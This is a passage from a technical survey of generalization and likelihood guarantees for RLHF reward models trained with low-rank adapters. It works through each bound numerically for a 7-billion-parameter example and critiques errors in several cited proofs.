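
J(π; f) is the average reward f of responses from π, and μ is a reference policy, for example the one that produced the responses in the dataset. It is necessary to subtract the reference policy's reward because comparisons only determine differences. The true reward of the resulting policy π̂ then falls short of that of any target policy π_tar by at most

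J(π_tar; f*) − J(π̂; f*) ≤ C · κ · √( c · log(N_b(1/n)/δ) / n )

The coefficient C measures how well the dataset covers the target policy. It is the largest ratio, over all f in F, of the difference in average error between the target policy's responses and the reference policy's to the root-mean-square error on the dataset's pairs. If no response is more than 100 times as likely under the target policy as in the data, C is at most 10. If the target policy is the reference policy, C is zero, so π̂ is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference.

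For long responses, the likelihood ratio gives a very weak limit on C. If a response has 50 tokens, each twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, the ratio is 2⁵⁰ and the limit on C is about 34 million. C may be far smaller when F is restricted, and with linear rewards it depends only on the average features of the responses. But some dependence on whole responses is unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately isn't enough when people compare entire trajectories, and that in the worst case the gap shrinks no faster than the square root of the likelihood ratio divided by n.

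FREEHAND's minimization is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set with a penalty on the likelihood. This theorem does not cover ordinary RLHF, which uses f̂ alone, in effect a confidence set with one member.

### Several annotators with a shared factor

Liu and colleagues use their bracketing bounds for personal adapters to derive a guarantee of this kind. Each of N annotators provides m comparisons, so n = N·m. Annotator i has their own true reward function and update BAᵢ. The method, P-ShareLoRA, trains the shared factor B on everyone's comparisons and each Aᵢ only on annotator i's.

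The table gives the capacity terms that follow from their three bounds on the log bracketing number, for the 26,865 comparisons in their experiment. It again assumes a single adapted matrix of width 4,096, a rank of 16, and five annotators.

| Parameters | Factor multiplying log n | Value | Value × ln(n)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for each annotator | N · d_out · d_in | 83,886,080 | 31,800 |
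| Separate adapters | N · r(d_out + d_in) | 655,360 | 249 |
| Adapters with shared B | r(d_out + N · d_in) | 393,216 | 149 |

Almost all of the reduction comes from limiting the rank. Sharing B cuts the remaining count by 40% here. For square matrices, sharing B can never cut it by more than half, because every annotator still needs their own Aᵢ.

Their policy theorem does not assume that the true updates have low rank. Put the N true updates side by side in one wide matrix with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and let Σ_tail be the sum of the squares of all singular values after the r-th. Let ν = s_r²/N. For annotator i, the gap to the target policy is at most a constant times

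√( log(N_b(1/n)/δ)/(n·ν) + (r·d_in + log(N/δ))/m + (1/ν)·√(Σ_tail/N) + bᵢ )

where bᵢ is the squared Frobenius distance between annotator i's true update and the corresponding block of the best shared rank-r approximation. Averaged over annotators, the theorem has the same form without bᵢ. The constants absorb κ.

The second term comes from personalization, because only annotator i's own comparisons can determine Aᵢ. This matrix has r·d_in = 65,536 entries in the example above, so with 5,373 comparisons per annotator, the second term alone is about 12.

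The terms with Σ_tail and bᵢ are biases that more data from the same annotators cannot remove. The bias from Σ_tail shrinks slowly as the approximation improves, because Σ_tail appears under two square roots. Suppose ν = 1 and the part of the update that rank r misses has a root-mean-square size of 0.1 per annotator. Then Σ_tail/N is 0.01, and its contribution to the gap is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 times the constant. Raising r reduces Σ_tail, but also lowers ν by replacing s_r with a smaller singular value. If r exceeds the rank of the combined true updates, ν is zero and the bound is infinite.

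The proof also seems to need a stronger assumption than the ones it lists. One lemma goes from close preference probabilities to close weights, but the stated assumption only limits how fast rewards can change with the weights, which gives the opposite implication. The inference can fail in the scalar-head case, where an update orthogonal to the head changes the weights without changing any score. A later step similarly uses smoothness to get an upper bound on the distance between two values of Aᵢ, when smoothness gives a lower bound. Both steps would be plausible if the likelihood were curved by some minimum amount in every direction, but redundant adapter parameters make that doubtful. The problem also affects the algorithm, because P-ShareLoRA's confidence set is a ball around the estimated weights.

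The theorem also assumes that, once n is large enough, the average squared error between any two reward functions in the class is at least 0.9 times as large on the sample as its true average. This assumption fails if two functions agree on every training pair but differ elsewhere, which is quite possible with hundreds of parameters per comparison.

Liu and colleagues also state how many comparisons per annotator are needed for an average gap of ε:

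m = O( (r·d_out + N·r·d_in)/(N·ε) · log(N/δ) )

This formula doesn't seem to follow from the theorem. If the gap is at most √(X/m) for some X, then guaranteeing a gap of ε requires m = X/ε², so the formula should have ε² in the denominator, which makes m 100 times larger at ε = 0.01. Liu and colleagues also give a 1/ε rate for full fine-tuning and attribute it to Zhu and colleagues' work on linear rewards, but Zhan and colleagues quote that work with 1/ε². Zhan and colleagues do get a 1/ε rate in their analysis of single actions, but only under the extra assumption that the best action beats every other by a fixed margin, which Liu and colleagues don't make. Correcting the rate doesn't change Liu and colleagues' comparison between methods, since the power of ε is the same for each.

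Their experiment used Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They took the five annotators with the most comparisons and capped each at 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for validation. The baselines were a single adapter for everyone, a separate adapter for each annotator, and a method by Park and colleagues that shares the first 70% of the layers and personalizes the rest. P-ShareLoRA was 74.65% accurate on Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for what Liu and colleagues call the state of the art. On GPT-J 6B, an older model, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%.

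These gains are small. With 6,190 validation comparisons, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.6 points, so the improvement on GPT-J is well within sampling error and the one on Llama-3 is suggestive. A different variant did best on each model, and both of these variants first train a common adapter on everyone's data and then personalize it. A third variant starts from the standard LoRA initialization, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it beat the baselines. All three have the same bracketing bound, so the count can't explain why the starting point mattered.

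### The guarantee for the running example

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the simplest version of the capacity term is p·ln(n)/n, where p is the number of trainable parameters. This version omits both κ and the leading constant, and keeps only n inside the logarithm, which makes the bound look tighter than it is. The earlier calculation, which kept the other factors, gave 7,600 at rank 16 even with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

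| What is trained | p | p·ln(n)/n at n = 100,000 | Comparisons needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven matrices per layer, in full | 6,476,005,376 | 746,000 | 1.8 trillion |
| Rank 16 on all seven | 39,976,960 | 4,600 | 9.2 billion |
| Rank 1 on all seven | 2,498,560 | 290 | 500 million |
| Rank 1 on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 8,192 | 0.94 | 1.1 million |
| Scalar head only | 4,096 | 0.47 | 540,000 |

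The last row is better supported than the others because Zhan and colleagues prove a bound of this form for rewards that are linear in fixed features, which include a scalar head on a frozen model.

The mean squared error in preference probability can't exceed 1, and a model that always answers 50% has an error of at most 0.25, so the guarantee is useful only if it is below 0.25. With the constant of 2 restored, this requires a capacity term below 0.125. No row in the table achieves this with 100,000 comparisons, not even the one that trains no adapter. The target of 0.1 is barely low enough, since it still allows a root-mean-square error of 0.45 in the probability.

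Bounds on reward differences are even weaker. With b = 1, κ² is 26, and a capacity term of 0.1 gives a bound of about 5 on the squared error. This bound is uninformative because the squared error between two reward differences in [−1, 1] is at most 4.

Bounding the error rate requires even more data. When f̂ and f* prefer different responses in a comparison, p_f̂ and p_f* lie on opposite sides of 50%, so they differ by at least |p_f* − 0.5|, and following f̂ instead of f* lowers accuracy by 2|p_f* − 0.5|. The error rate of f̂ therefore exceeds that of f* by at most twice the average error in probability. This bound is at most 2√(2T) for a capacity term T. Guaranteeing that the error rate of f̂ is within ten percentage points of that of f* requires T = 0.00125. At rank 16, that takes about 880 billion comparisons, over 600,000 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2.

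At rank 16, the confidence set includes a reward function that gives every response the same score, whatever the annotators chose. This constant function has a total log-likelihood of −100,000 × log 2, or about −69,000. No function can have a log-likelihood above zero, so the constant function is at most about 69,000 below the best fit, well within the allowed gap ζ of about 460 million. Under a constant reward, every policy has the same value as the reference, so no policy's worst case can be better than zero. The reference policy achieves zero by definition, so FREEHAND cannot improve its objective by choosing another policy. The same thing happens whenever the capacity term exceeds log 2, about 0.69. For a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix, the term is already 0.94.

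A rank-16 reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons could still be good, but the guarantee can't be the reason to trust it. The guarantee is an upper limit that has to hold for every f* in the class and every distribution of pairs. In practice, Liu and colleagues' models got about three quarters of held-out comparisons right with far less data.

### Several comparisons per prompt

The calculation above treats the 100,000 comparisons as independent, as Zhan and colleagues' theorem requires. Preference datasets often contain several comparisons for each prompt. For example, if annotators see four responses to each prompt and every pair becomes a comparison, each prompt yields six comparisons, so 100,000 comparisons come from about 16,667 prompts.

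If annotators judge each pair separately, f* still belongs to the confidence set and the bound on the training pairs still holds, because the argument that no function beats f* by much only requires each judgment to follow the Bradley–Terry model given its pair and the earlier data. The dependence does weaken the step from the training pairs to new prompts. Suppose a reward function is badly wrong on one prompt in 10,000 and right on the rest. A sample of 100,000 independent prompts has a 0.005% chance of missing all the bad ones, but a sample of 16,667 has a 19% chance, however many comparisons each prompt has.

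If the six comparisons come from a single ranking, the judgments are dependent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also determined the result for A and C. With three equally good responses, independent judgments would form a cycle a quarter of the time, while a ranking never does. Multiplying the six probabilities therefore counts some of the evidence more than once, and the likelihood argument no longer holds as written. Using a probability model for the entire ranking and treating each prompt as one observation repairs it.

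The simplest safe choice is to keep one randomly chosen comparison per prompt, which restores independence but discards data. In the running example, n falls to 16,667 and the capacity term at rank 16 rises from 4,600 to about 23,000. Using all six comparisons per prompt should do somewhat better in practice, but in the worst case the effective sample size for new prompts is still the number of prompts.

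## Generalization bounds proved for low-rank adapters

Unlike the likelihood guarantee, a generalization bound needs neither the Bradley–Terry model nor realizability, because it only compares a reward model's loss on fresh comparisons, R(f), with the same model's average loss on the training comparisons, R̂(f). It says that, with high probability,

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ G for every f in F

Adding G to the training loss of a finished reward model then gives an upper bound on its expected loss. If the annotators' preferences form cycles, the training loss stays high, but the bound still holds. The bound also limits the estimation error, because f̂ has the lowest training loss in F. Its expected loss is therefore at most 2G above the lowest expected loss in F, however large the approximation error is.

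However, G usually has a slower rate. For a capacity term T, it is usually of order √T, whereas the likelihood guarantee is of order T. When T is 0.0001, G is therefore usually of order 0.01. Arunan proves the faster rate for a single adapter, of order r·d·log n/n, but assumes that the target update has rank at most r.

### Carrying a bound over to comparisons

Most published bounds are for a loss that depends on one output per example, while the loss on a comparison depends on two rewards. The bounds can be adapted to comparisons with little change. The logistic loss −log σ(t) has a slope between −1 and 0, so changing the reward difference t by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount. Since reward differences can be off by twice as much as rewards, a cover of the rewards with accuracy ε/2 gives a cover of the losses with accuracy ε. For p parameters, halving ε adds only p·log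 2 to the logarithm of the covering number. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves the one-output version of this step.

Rademacher complexity behaves similarly. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying a function with slope at most 1 to every output doesn't raise the complexity. The complexity of the reward differences is at most the complexity on the preferred responses plus the complexity on the rejected ones, so going from single responses to pairs raises it by a factor of at most two.

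Many theorems also require the loss to lie between 0 and 1. If rewards lie between 0 and b, the logistic loss ranges from log(1 + e^(−b)) to log(1 + e^b), an interval of length exactly b. For b ≥ 1, multiplying the bound by b is enough to account for this range. At b = 5 this is a factor of 5, compared with the κ² of 23,000 in the likelihood guarantee. The gap bound avoids κ because it does not limit how far the learned rewards can be from the true ones.

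The error rate is at most the expected logistic loss divided by log 2, but this bound is loose. For example, a reward model that gives the preferred response a probability of 70% in every comparison makes no errors, yet its loss of 0.357 only implies an error rate below 51.5%. Bounding the error rate directly is better, and some of the results below do so.

### Counting the bits in an adapter

Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, bound the gap by the amount of information that an adapter can store about its training data. They start from an inequality by Xu and Raginsky, which says that the average gap is at most √(2σ²I/n). Here I is the mutual information between the training set and the trained adapter, and σ measures how much the loss varies. Any loss between 0 and 1 has σ ≤ 1/2, including the error rate. An adapter with p parameters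 of q bits each can't hold more than p·q·log 2 units of information, so

average gap ≤ √( 2σ²·p·q·log 2 / n ), with p = r·Σ(d_in + d_out)

The lemma is printed with the sum over matrices outside the square root. This must be a mistake, because Zhu and colleagues say that training one factor instead of both reduces the bound by a factor of √2 for square matrices, which is true only if the sum is inside.

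The bound holds for any architecture and has no hidden constants, so we can evaluate it for the running example. The table uses 16-bit parameters and a loss between 0 and 1.

| What is trained | Parameters | Bound on the average gap at n = 100,000 | Comparisons needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors, rank 16 | 39,976,960 | 47 | 22 billion |
| B only, rank 16 | 21,757,952 | 35 | 12 billion |
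| A only, rank 16 | 18,219,008 | 32 | 10 billion |
| Both factors, rank 1 | 2,498,560 | 12 | 1.4 billion |
| Both factors, rank 1, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 8,192 | 0.67 | 4.5 million |

A gap can't exceed 1, so the first four bounds are vacuous. The last is not much better, since with a training error of 25%, a gap of 67 points allows a test error as high as 92%.

Zhu and colleagues use the bound to argue for freezing A at random values and training only B, but the bound depends only on the number of trained parameters and is slightly lower for training A alone in the running example. They prefer training B because of a separate theorem about linear regression. Freezing A restricts the update to r random combinations of the inputs, while freezing B restricts its outputs to r random directions, which loses more when r is small and all the outputs matter. In their experiments with Llama 2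 7B, training B alone at rank 64 gave 46.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 44.8% for training both factors at rank 32, which takes about as many parameters.

The preference for training B can reverse in a reward model, though Zhu and colleagues don't discuss that case. In the scalar-head case, the adapter affects the score only through v = AᵀBᵀw. Training A alone can reach every v if Bᵀw isn't zero, while training B alone can reach only the r-dimensional row space of A, which has 16 of 11,008 dimensions for the last down matrix in the running example. In earlier layers, many output directions affect the score, so the argument for training B may still apply.

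### Freezing one factor at random

Zhu and colleagues' bound is an average over training sets and random initializations, so a single training run could have a much larger gap. Kratsios and colleagues prove a bound that holds with high probability for one run, and for every function in the class at once. They consider a fully connected network with L hidden layers of width W, d inputs and D outputs. Every layer has an adapter whose factor B is random and frozen, and the entries of A have a fixed size limit. The loss has slope at most 1 and lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

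G ≤ 24·√(p·Γ/n) + a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n), with p = r·(W(L − 1) + d + D)

The factor Γ is (cL + 1)·log(2S + 2S₀), where S bounds the entries of the updates, S₀ is the largest pretrained weight, and c is an unspecified constant. The bound also holds if A is frozen and B is trained.

The abstract gives the rate as √r/√n up to logarithms, treating the architecture as fixed. The bound depends on the width W and depth L through p and Γ. If c were the same for all networks, the number of examples needed would grow as r·W·L², but the proof allows c to depend on W, L and d.

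The constants are large. The first term falls below 1 only when n exceeds 576·p·Γ, and the proof requires Γ to be at least 1 + log 2, about 1.69. With that minimum Γ and the 18 million parameters of A from the running example, the formula gives 18 billion comparisons, which would only bring the bound down to the trivial value. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so this figure is only a rough indication.

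One step in the proof is wrong but easy to repair. It bounds each entry of BA by the size limit on A times the absolute value of the sum of r entries of B. This can fail when the entries have mixed signs. For example, the row (1, −1) of B times the column (1, −1) of A gives 2, but the entries in that row of B sum to zero. Summing the absolute values of the entries repairs the step. S then grows with r rather than √r, which changes only a logarithmic term in the bound.

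Kratsios and colleagues describe their rate as optimal because they also prove a lower bound, but that bound doesn't show how the generalization gap depends on rank. In their proof, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, for example a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1, and the label is always 0. (They assume a variance of 1/2, which is impossible on this interval. The maximum is 1/4, the variance of the coin flip.) The loss is the absolute error, and they choose A so that the network computes f(x) = x. For the coin flip, the expected loss is then 1/2 and the training loss is the fraction of ones. These typically differ by about 1/(2√n).

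The theorem states only that the gap probably exceeds 1/n, which is much weaker than the 1/√n in the abstract, although a gap above 1/(2√n) occurs about a third of the time. The construction also inverts B in a way that requires r to be at least the layer's width, while the theorem assumes that r is smaller. Neither problem matters much for the 1/√n rate, because the class also includes the unmodified pretrained network, obtained by setting A to zero. If that network's loss varies across examples, its gap is of order 1/√n. The lower bound therefore reflects ordinary sampling noise, which affects even a single untrained function. The theorem does not settle whether the √r in the upper bound is necessary.

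In experiments with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the gap between training and test performance generally grew with the rank r, but more slowly than √r.

Kratsios and colleagues also argue that training both factors should give a much larger bound, because BA is then quadratic in the trained parameters. This seems to overstate the difference, since one can cover the products BA directly, as in the earlier count. Freezing a factor helps mainly by roughly halving the number of trained parameters.

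### Low-rank weights and low-rank updates

Ledent and colleagues' bound also requires on the order of W·r·L² examples, but their r is the rank of the weight matrices themselves. They are motivated by evidence that deep networks trained by gradient descent tend to develop weights and activations of approximately low rank. To cover matrices that are only approximately low rank, they use Schatten quasi-norms, which are based on the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values, where p is now an exponent. As p approaches zero, this sum approaches the rank. A matrix with 16 singular values of 1 and 4,080 of 0.000001 has rank 4,096, but at p = 1/2 the sum is only about 20.

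A low-rank update doesn't make the adapted weight matrix low-rank. Adding a matrix of rank 16 to a pretrained matrix of rank 4,096 gives a matrix of rank at least 4,080. Substituting the adapter's rank into Ledent and colleagues' formula would therefore make the requirement 255 times too small, unless the pretrained matrix has rapidly decaying singular values.

The covering argument for adapters can use the update's rank because W₀ is the same for every function in the class and doesn't need covering. The argument requires W₀ to be independent of the comparisons, so it would fail if pretraining had used them.

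### Bounds based on norms and margins

Some bounds don't involve the rank. *BQ-LoRA* (2026), which studies adapters whose entries are stored as signs, considers scalar predictors of the form u · Wx, where u is a fixed unit vector. If W has spectral norm at most ρ and every input has norm at most R, the Rademacher complexity is at most ρR/√n whatever the rank of W, because this is again the scalar-head case.

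For comparisons, R becomes 2R because the input is the difference between two hidden states. A normalized hidden state of width 4,096 has length 64, so with ρ = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the complexity is at most 0.40. The bound on the gap is roughly twice that, or 0.81, which is too large to be useful but far below the 47 from counting bits. The bound covers only one linear layer followed by a fixed head, and *BQ-LoRA* notes that outputs with many dimensions add a dimension factor.

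*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) extends norm-based bounds to attention modules, using the trace norm of the update (the sum of its singular values). It assumes that the loss is bounded and has limited slope, and that the frozen activations are limited in size. For several consecutive modules, it also assumes that a finite but possibly large constant limits how much the updates in one module can change the inputs to the next.

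*BoostLoRA* (Anantha, Levato and Price, 2026) uses margins to bound the error rate. Its method trains a series of adapters, each on the examples that the current model gets wrong, and merges each one into the weights before training the next. Each adapter has rank 2 and 12 parameters. Successive adapters use different singular directions of the pretrained matrices, so 20 rounds produce a rank-40 update from 240 trained parameters. Training the low-rank factors freely would take 327,680 parameters for a rank-40 update to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so rank alone is a poor measure of capacity here. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the method brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 89.1% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for full fine-tuning.

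The margin of an example is the log-probability of the best correct answer minus that of the best incorrect one. In a reward model, it would simply be f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻). For any threshold θ > 0, the theorem states that

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + 2X·B_total/(θ√n) + √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

B_total is the sum, over all rounds, of the limits on the lengths of the trained parameter vectors, and X is the maximum length of the feature vectors that multiply them. With 100,000 comparisons, the middle term is below 0.1 if X·B_total/θ is below about 16. The last term is 0.005 at δ = 0.01.

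The derivation treats the change in margin as linear in each round's parameters, which is only approximately true. The features in later rounds also depend on weights that earlier rounds fitted to the same data. A standard Rademacher bound requires a function class fixed independently of the data, so the proof would have to account for this dependence.

Anantha and colleagues call their bound non-vacuous, a standard that depends on the task. An upper limit of 70% on the error rate would be informative for maths problems, where a random answer is almost always wrong, but vacuous for a two-way comparison, where a random choice is wrong only half the time.

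Counting bits may work better for such a small adapter. If 240 parameters of 16 bits each determine everything that training changes, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the average gap between training and test error is 0.12 for 100,000 comparisons. The bound applies directly to the error rate and needs no linear approximation. A reward model with a training error of 25% would then have an expected test error of at most 37%, although nobody has shown that 240 parameters are enough to reach 25%.

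### The claimed rank ceiling of 32

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a random adapter drawn from a distribution. Before seeing the data, one fixes a distribution P over adapters, the prior. After training, one chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, usually the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. The average test loss under Q then exceeds the average training loss by at most

√( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

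where KL(Q‖P) measures how far the posterior is from the prior.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, applies this to LoRA and concludes that 52,000 training examples, the size of the Alpaca instruction dataset, imply a rank below 32 for Llama 2 7B. The derivation ends with the condition

r < n / (c₀·(d_in + d_out)·log n)

and never gives c₀ a value. It also uses 12,288 for d_in + d_out, although the thesis adapts the query and value matrices, for which the sum is 8,192, as its main text correctly says. There are 64 such matrices, and the condition counts only one.

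| Matrices counted | d_in + d_out | Rank limit if c₀ = 1 | c₀ needed for a limit of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12,288 | 0.39 | 0.012 |
| One | 8,192 | 0.58 | 0.018 |
| All 64 | 8,192 | 0.009 | 0.0003 |

With c₀ = 1, the condition rules out even rank 1. A smaller c₀ would loosen the condition, but the proof's choice of prior limits how much this can help. Guo sets the prior variance to the mean square of the trained weights. For p parameters, the KL term is then (p/2)(s − log s), where s is the posterior variance divided by the prior variance. This is smallest at s = 1, where it equals p/2. The bound on the gap is therefore at least √(p/(4n)), which is below 1 only if p is less than 4n = 208,000. An adapter on one matrix could have a rank of up to 25, but an adapter on 64 matrices has too many parameters even at rank 1, with 524,288. Even the limit of 25 requires noise as large as the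 weights, which would probably ruin the adapter.

So the recalculation doesn't support the ceiling of 32. A worked example in the thesis has a similar problem. For rank 16 and 2,000 documents, it evaluates √(r(d_in + d_out)/n) as 0.18, but the formula gives 8.1 for one matrix and 65 for all 64 matrices.

Guo also reports numerical bounds for Llama 2 at rank 16, on a scale where 1 is roughly the loss from guessing uniformly among the tokens in the vocabulary. When each document counts as one example, the bounds for all three model sizes are above 1, from 1.07 to 1.15. They fall below 1, to between 0.82 and 0.92, only when each token counts as an example. The token-level bound rises from 0.86 at rank 4 to 1.07 at rank 64, which is the only other support for a ceiling near rank 32. A reward model can't benefit from counting tokens because each comparison has only one label.

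*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) is closer to the reward-model case. It applies PAC-Bayes to safety judges, which are language models that classify another model's outputs, and adapts them with small updates. One method it discusses, LoRA-XS, trains only an r × r matrix between frozen factors. Compared with an ordinary rank-4 adapter, using rank-4 LoRA-XS on all 224 matrices of the running example would reduce the trained parameters from 10 million to 3,584 and Zhu and colleagues' bound from 24 to 0.45.

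The guarantee for judges covers the outputs of one fixed generator. In RLHF, the generator changes as it learns to score highly, so the same kind of guarantee for a reward model would cover responses like those in the comparison data, but not necessarily the trained generator's responses.

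## Which functions a low-rank adapter can express

Every bound so far gets smaller as the adapter shrinks, but a small class of reward functions is useful only if it contains a good one. A class with one member has no estimation error, but that member could be wrong about most comparisons. Zeng and Lee worked out what rank is enough for adapters to turn a given frozen network into a given target network. For a reward model, a natural target is the same model after full training. If adapters can reproduce it, restricting training to adapters loses nothing that full training achieved.

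### Linear networks

Suppose the frozen model multiplies its input by L square matrices of width D, with no activation functions in between, and the target is a single matrix W̄. The gap is E = W̄ − W_L⋯W₁. If every layer gets an adapter with an update Δₗ of rank at most r, the smallest achievable distance to the target in spectral norm is

min ‖(W_L + Δ_L)⋯(W₁ + Δ₁) − W̄‖ = s_{rL+1}(E)

where s_j denotes the j-th largest singular value. The L adapters therefore act like a single correction of rank rL. With the gap from the earlier example, whose singular values are 5, 2 and 0.5, rank-1 adapters on two layers get within 0.5 of the target, and rank-1 adapters on three layers match it exactly.

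To see why no adapters can do better, expand the product for two layers:

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁)

Each term on the right contains one update as a factor, so its rank is at most r, and the sum has rank at most 2r. With L layers there are L such terms, so the sum has rank at most rL. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, it can't be closer to E than s_{rL+1}(E).

To reach that limit, Zeng and Lee split the best rank-rL approximation of E into L pieces of rank r and solve for one update at a time. For two layers, the updates are Δ₁ = W₂⁻¹E₁ and Δ₂ = E₂(W₁ + Δ₁)⁻¹. For example, suppose W₁ and W₂ are the 2 × 2 identity and the target is diagonal with entries 3 and 2, so E is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. Then Δ₁ adds 2 to the upper-left entry of W₁, and Δ₂ adds 1 to the lower-right entry of W₂. Each update has rank 1, and the product of the adapted matrices equals the target.

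The construction needs these inverses to exist, which is a mild assumption because random matrices satisfy it with probability 1. But an inverse can be very large. If W₂ shrinks some direction by a factor of 1,000, then Δ₁ may have to be 1,000 times larger than the piece of the gap it corrects. In the covering count, raising every size limit S_k from 1 to 1,000 adds only 6.9 to each logarithm, although large updates can also raise the Lipschitz constants.

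In a linear network, only the adapters' total rank matters. Their ranks can differ between layers, and one adapter of rank rL on a single layer does as well as rank-r adapters on all L layers.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. If the inputs are bounded, a large enough bias keeps the unit's input positive, so the unit is linear. For example, ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x for inputs between −1 and 1. Zeng and Lee make every layer except the last linear by giving it large biases, then use the last layer's bias to remove the accumulated offset. The result for linear networks then applies, so an L-layer network can match a one-layer ReLU target whenever rL is at least the rank of the gap.

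For a target with L̄ layers, they assign M = ⌊L/L̄⌋ consecutive frozen layers to each target layer. An exact match is then possible if

r ≥ (largest rank of any target layer's gap) / M

When both networks have random weights, the gaps have full rank and the threshold becomes D/M. Adapters at this rank have about 2D²L̄ parameters, twice as many as the target network. LoRA saves parameters only if the frozen model resembles the target. For example, if every gap has rank 32 and M = 2, rank 16 is enough at any width.

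Assigning the frozen model's layers unevenly to target layers can lower the threshold further. Suppose a four-layer frozen model has to match a two-layer target, and its first layer already matches the target's first layer. That layer needs no adapter, and the other three can all be adapted to match the target's second layer, which lowers the threshold from D/2 to D/3.

Below the threshold, Zeng and Lee bound the average distance between the outputs of the adapted and target networks. Let eᵢ = s_{rM+1} of the i-th gap, the part of that layer that the adapters miss. The bound is

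β · Σᵢ eᵢ · ( max over k of (‖W̄ₖ‖_F + eₖ) )^(L̄ − i)

where β depends on the size of the inputs and of the target's weights and biases. An error in an early layer grows with the norm of every later layer, so the bound is informative only for shallow targets. A matrix of width 4,096 whose entries have variance 1/4,096 has a Frobenius norm of about 64. With 32 such layers, the bound multiplies the error in the first one by at least 64³¹, or about 10⁵⁶.

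The proof also contains a mistake that makes β too small. It treats the Frobenius norm of the inputs' second-moment matrix as equal to its trace, which is true only if all inputs lie along one line. Using the trace instead fixes the proof. For 4,096 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the trace is 4,096 and the Frobenius norm is 64, so the corrected bound on the squared error of a one-layer target is 64 times larger.

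Zeng and Lee tested the threshold on networks of width D = 16, with two frozen layers for a one-layer linear target and four for a two-layer ReLU target. M is 2 in both cases, so the predicted threshold is 8, and the error was close to zero from rank 8 upwards. When they pretrained the frozen model on the target distribution, a lower rank was enough. Gradient training did as well as the constructed adapters in the linear case and better at small ranks in the ReLU case, so the construction isn't optimal there. They suspect that it wastes rank by forcing the network's intermediate outputs to match the target's, when only the final outputs matter.

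At width 16, a rank-8 adapter has 256 parameters, as many as the matrix it modifies. The experiment therefore confirms the theory but doesn't show that a small adapter is enough.

### Transformers and the running example

For transformers, Zeng and Lee compare a frozen and a target model with the same number of blocks. An exact match is possible if the adapter rank r is at least half the largest rank gap between the models. This threshold is at most half the embedding size. Half the gap is enough because attention scores depend on the product of the key and query matrices, and each matrix has its own adapter, so together the two adapters can correct a gap of rank 2r. The adapters on the value and output matrices combine in a similar way to match the input to the feed-forward block.

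The proof matches the adapted model's attention scores to the target model's before the softmax (the function that turns scores into attention probabilities), then matches the first output of the feed-forward layer before the ReLU. The feed-forward layer's second matrix stays frozen in every block but the last, so the hidden states of the two models differ by a fixed linear map, which the next block's adapters undo. This step relies on leaving out skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. With them, part of the hidden state would bypass the frozen matrix, and in general no single linear map would relate the two models' hidden states.

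Since the match happens before each nonlinear function, the choice of function hardly matters. *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal* (2025) extends the theorem to transformers with a modified softmax, and *GraphLoRA* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to graph neural networks.

At width 4,096, the guarantee of an exact match requires rank 2,048. Adapters of that rank on all seven matrices of the running example would have 5.1 billion parameters, 79% as many as the frozen matrices. The simple capacity term p·ln(n)/n would be about 590,000, compared with 746,000 for full training, so LoRA would lose almost all of its statistical advantage. In practice, ranks are usually between 16 and 256. At rank 16, the theorem guarantees a match only if every gap has rank at most 32.

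The figure of 2,048 is only a rough guide to a real model. It is a sufficient rank, but a smaller one may also work. Llama 2 also differs from the model in the theorem. It has skip connections and normalization layers, and it lacks the trainable biases that the construction uses. Each attention head is only 128 wide, so the product of its key and query matrices has rank at most 128, which violates the theorem's assumption that these products are invertible.

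Variants of LoRA can reach a high rank with fewer parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) analyses one that multiplies two rank-r matrices entry by entry, giving a rank of up to r². At r = 16 and width 4,096, the update can have rank 256, but it has at most 261,632 degrees of freedom, while the set of all rank-256 matrices has about 2 million dimensions. The variant can express every matrix of rank 16 but only a small subset of those with rank 17 to 256, and a given target is unlikely to be in that subset.

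### Other ways to adapt a frozen model

Training only the final layers takes less compute than LoRA. But Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer is random and frozen, then with probability 1 no choice of the later layers exactly matches even a one-layer target. Wherever all units of the first layer are off, its output is zero, so the later layers give the same output for all those inputs, while the target's output usually varies across them.

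The published proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that the region where all frozen units are off can lie inside the corresponding region of the target only if the two layers have identical weights. This is false in two dimensions, where the regions are wedges and a narrow wedge can fit inside a wide one. The conclusion still holds if inputs range over the whole space, because the frozen layer also loses one direction wherever a single unit is off. It can fail for bounded inputs, since large frozen biases could keep every unit on, and the frozen layer would then lose no directions.

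The result concerns random features and exact matches. Training a scalar head on a frozen language model is also final-layer training, but pretrained features are far from random. The head alone had the smallest capacity term in the running example, 0.47. Whether a good reward function is linear in the pretrained features has to be tested empirically.

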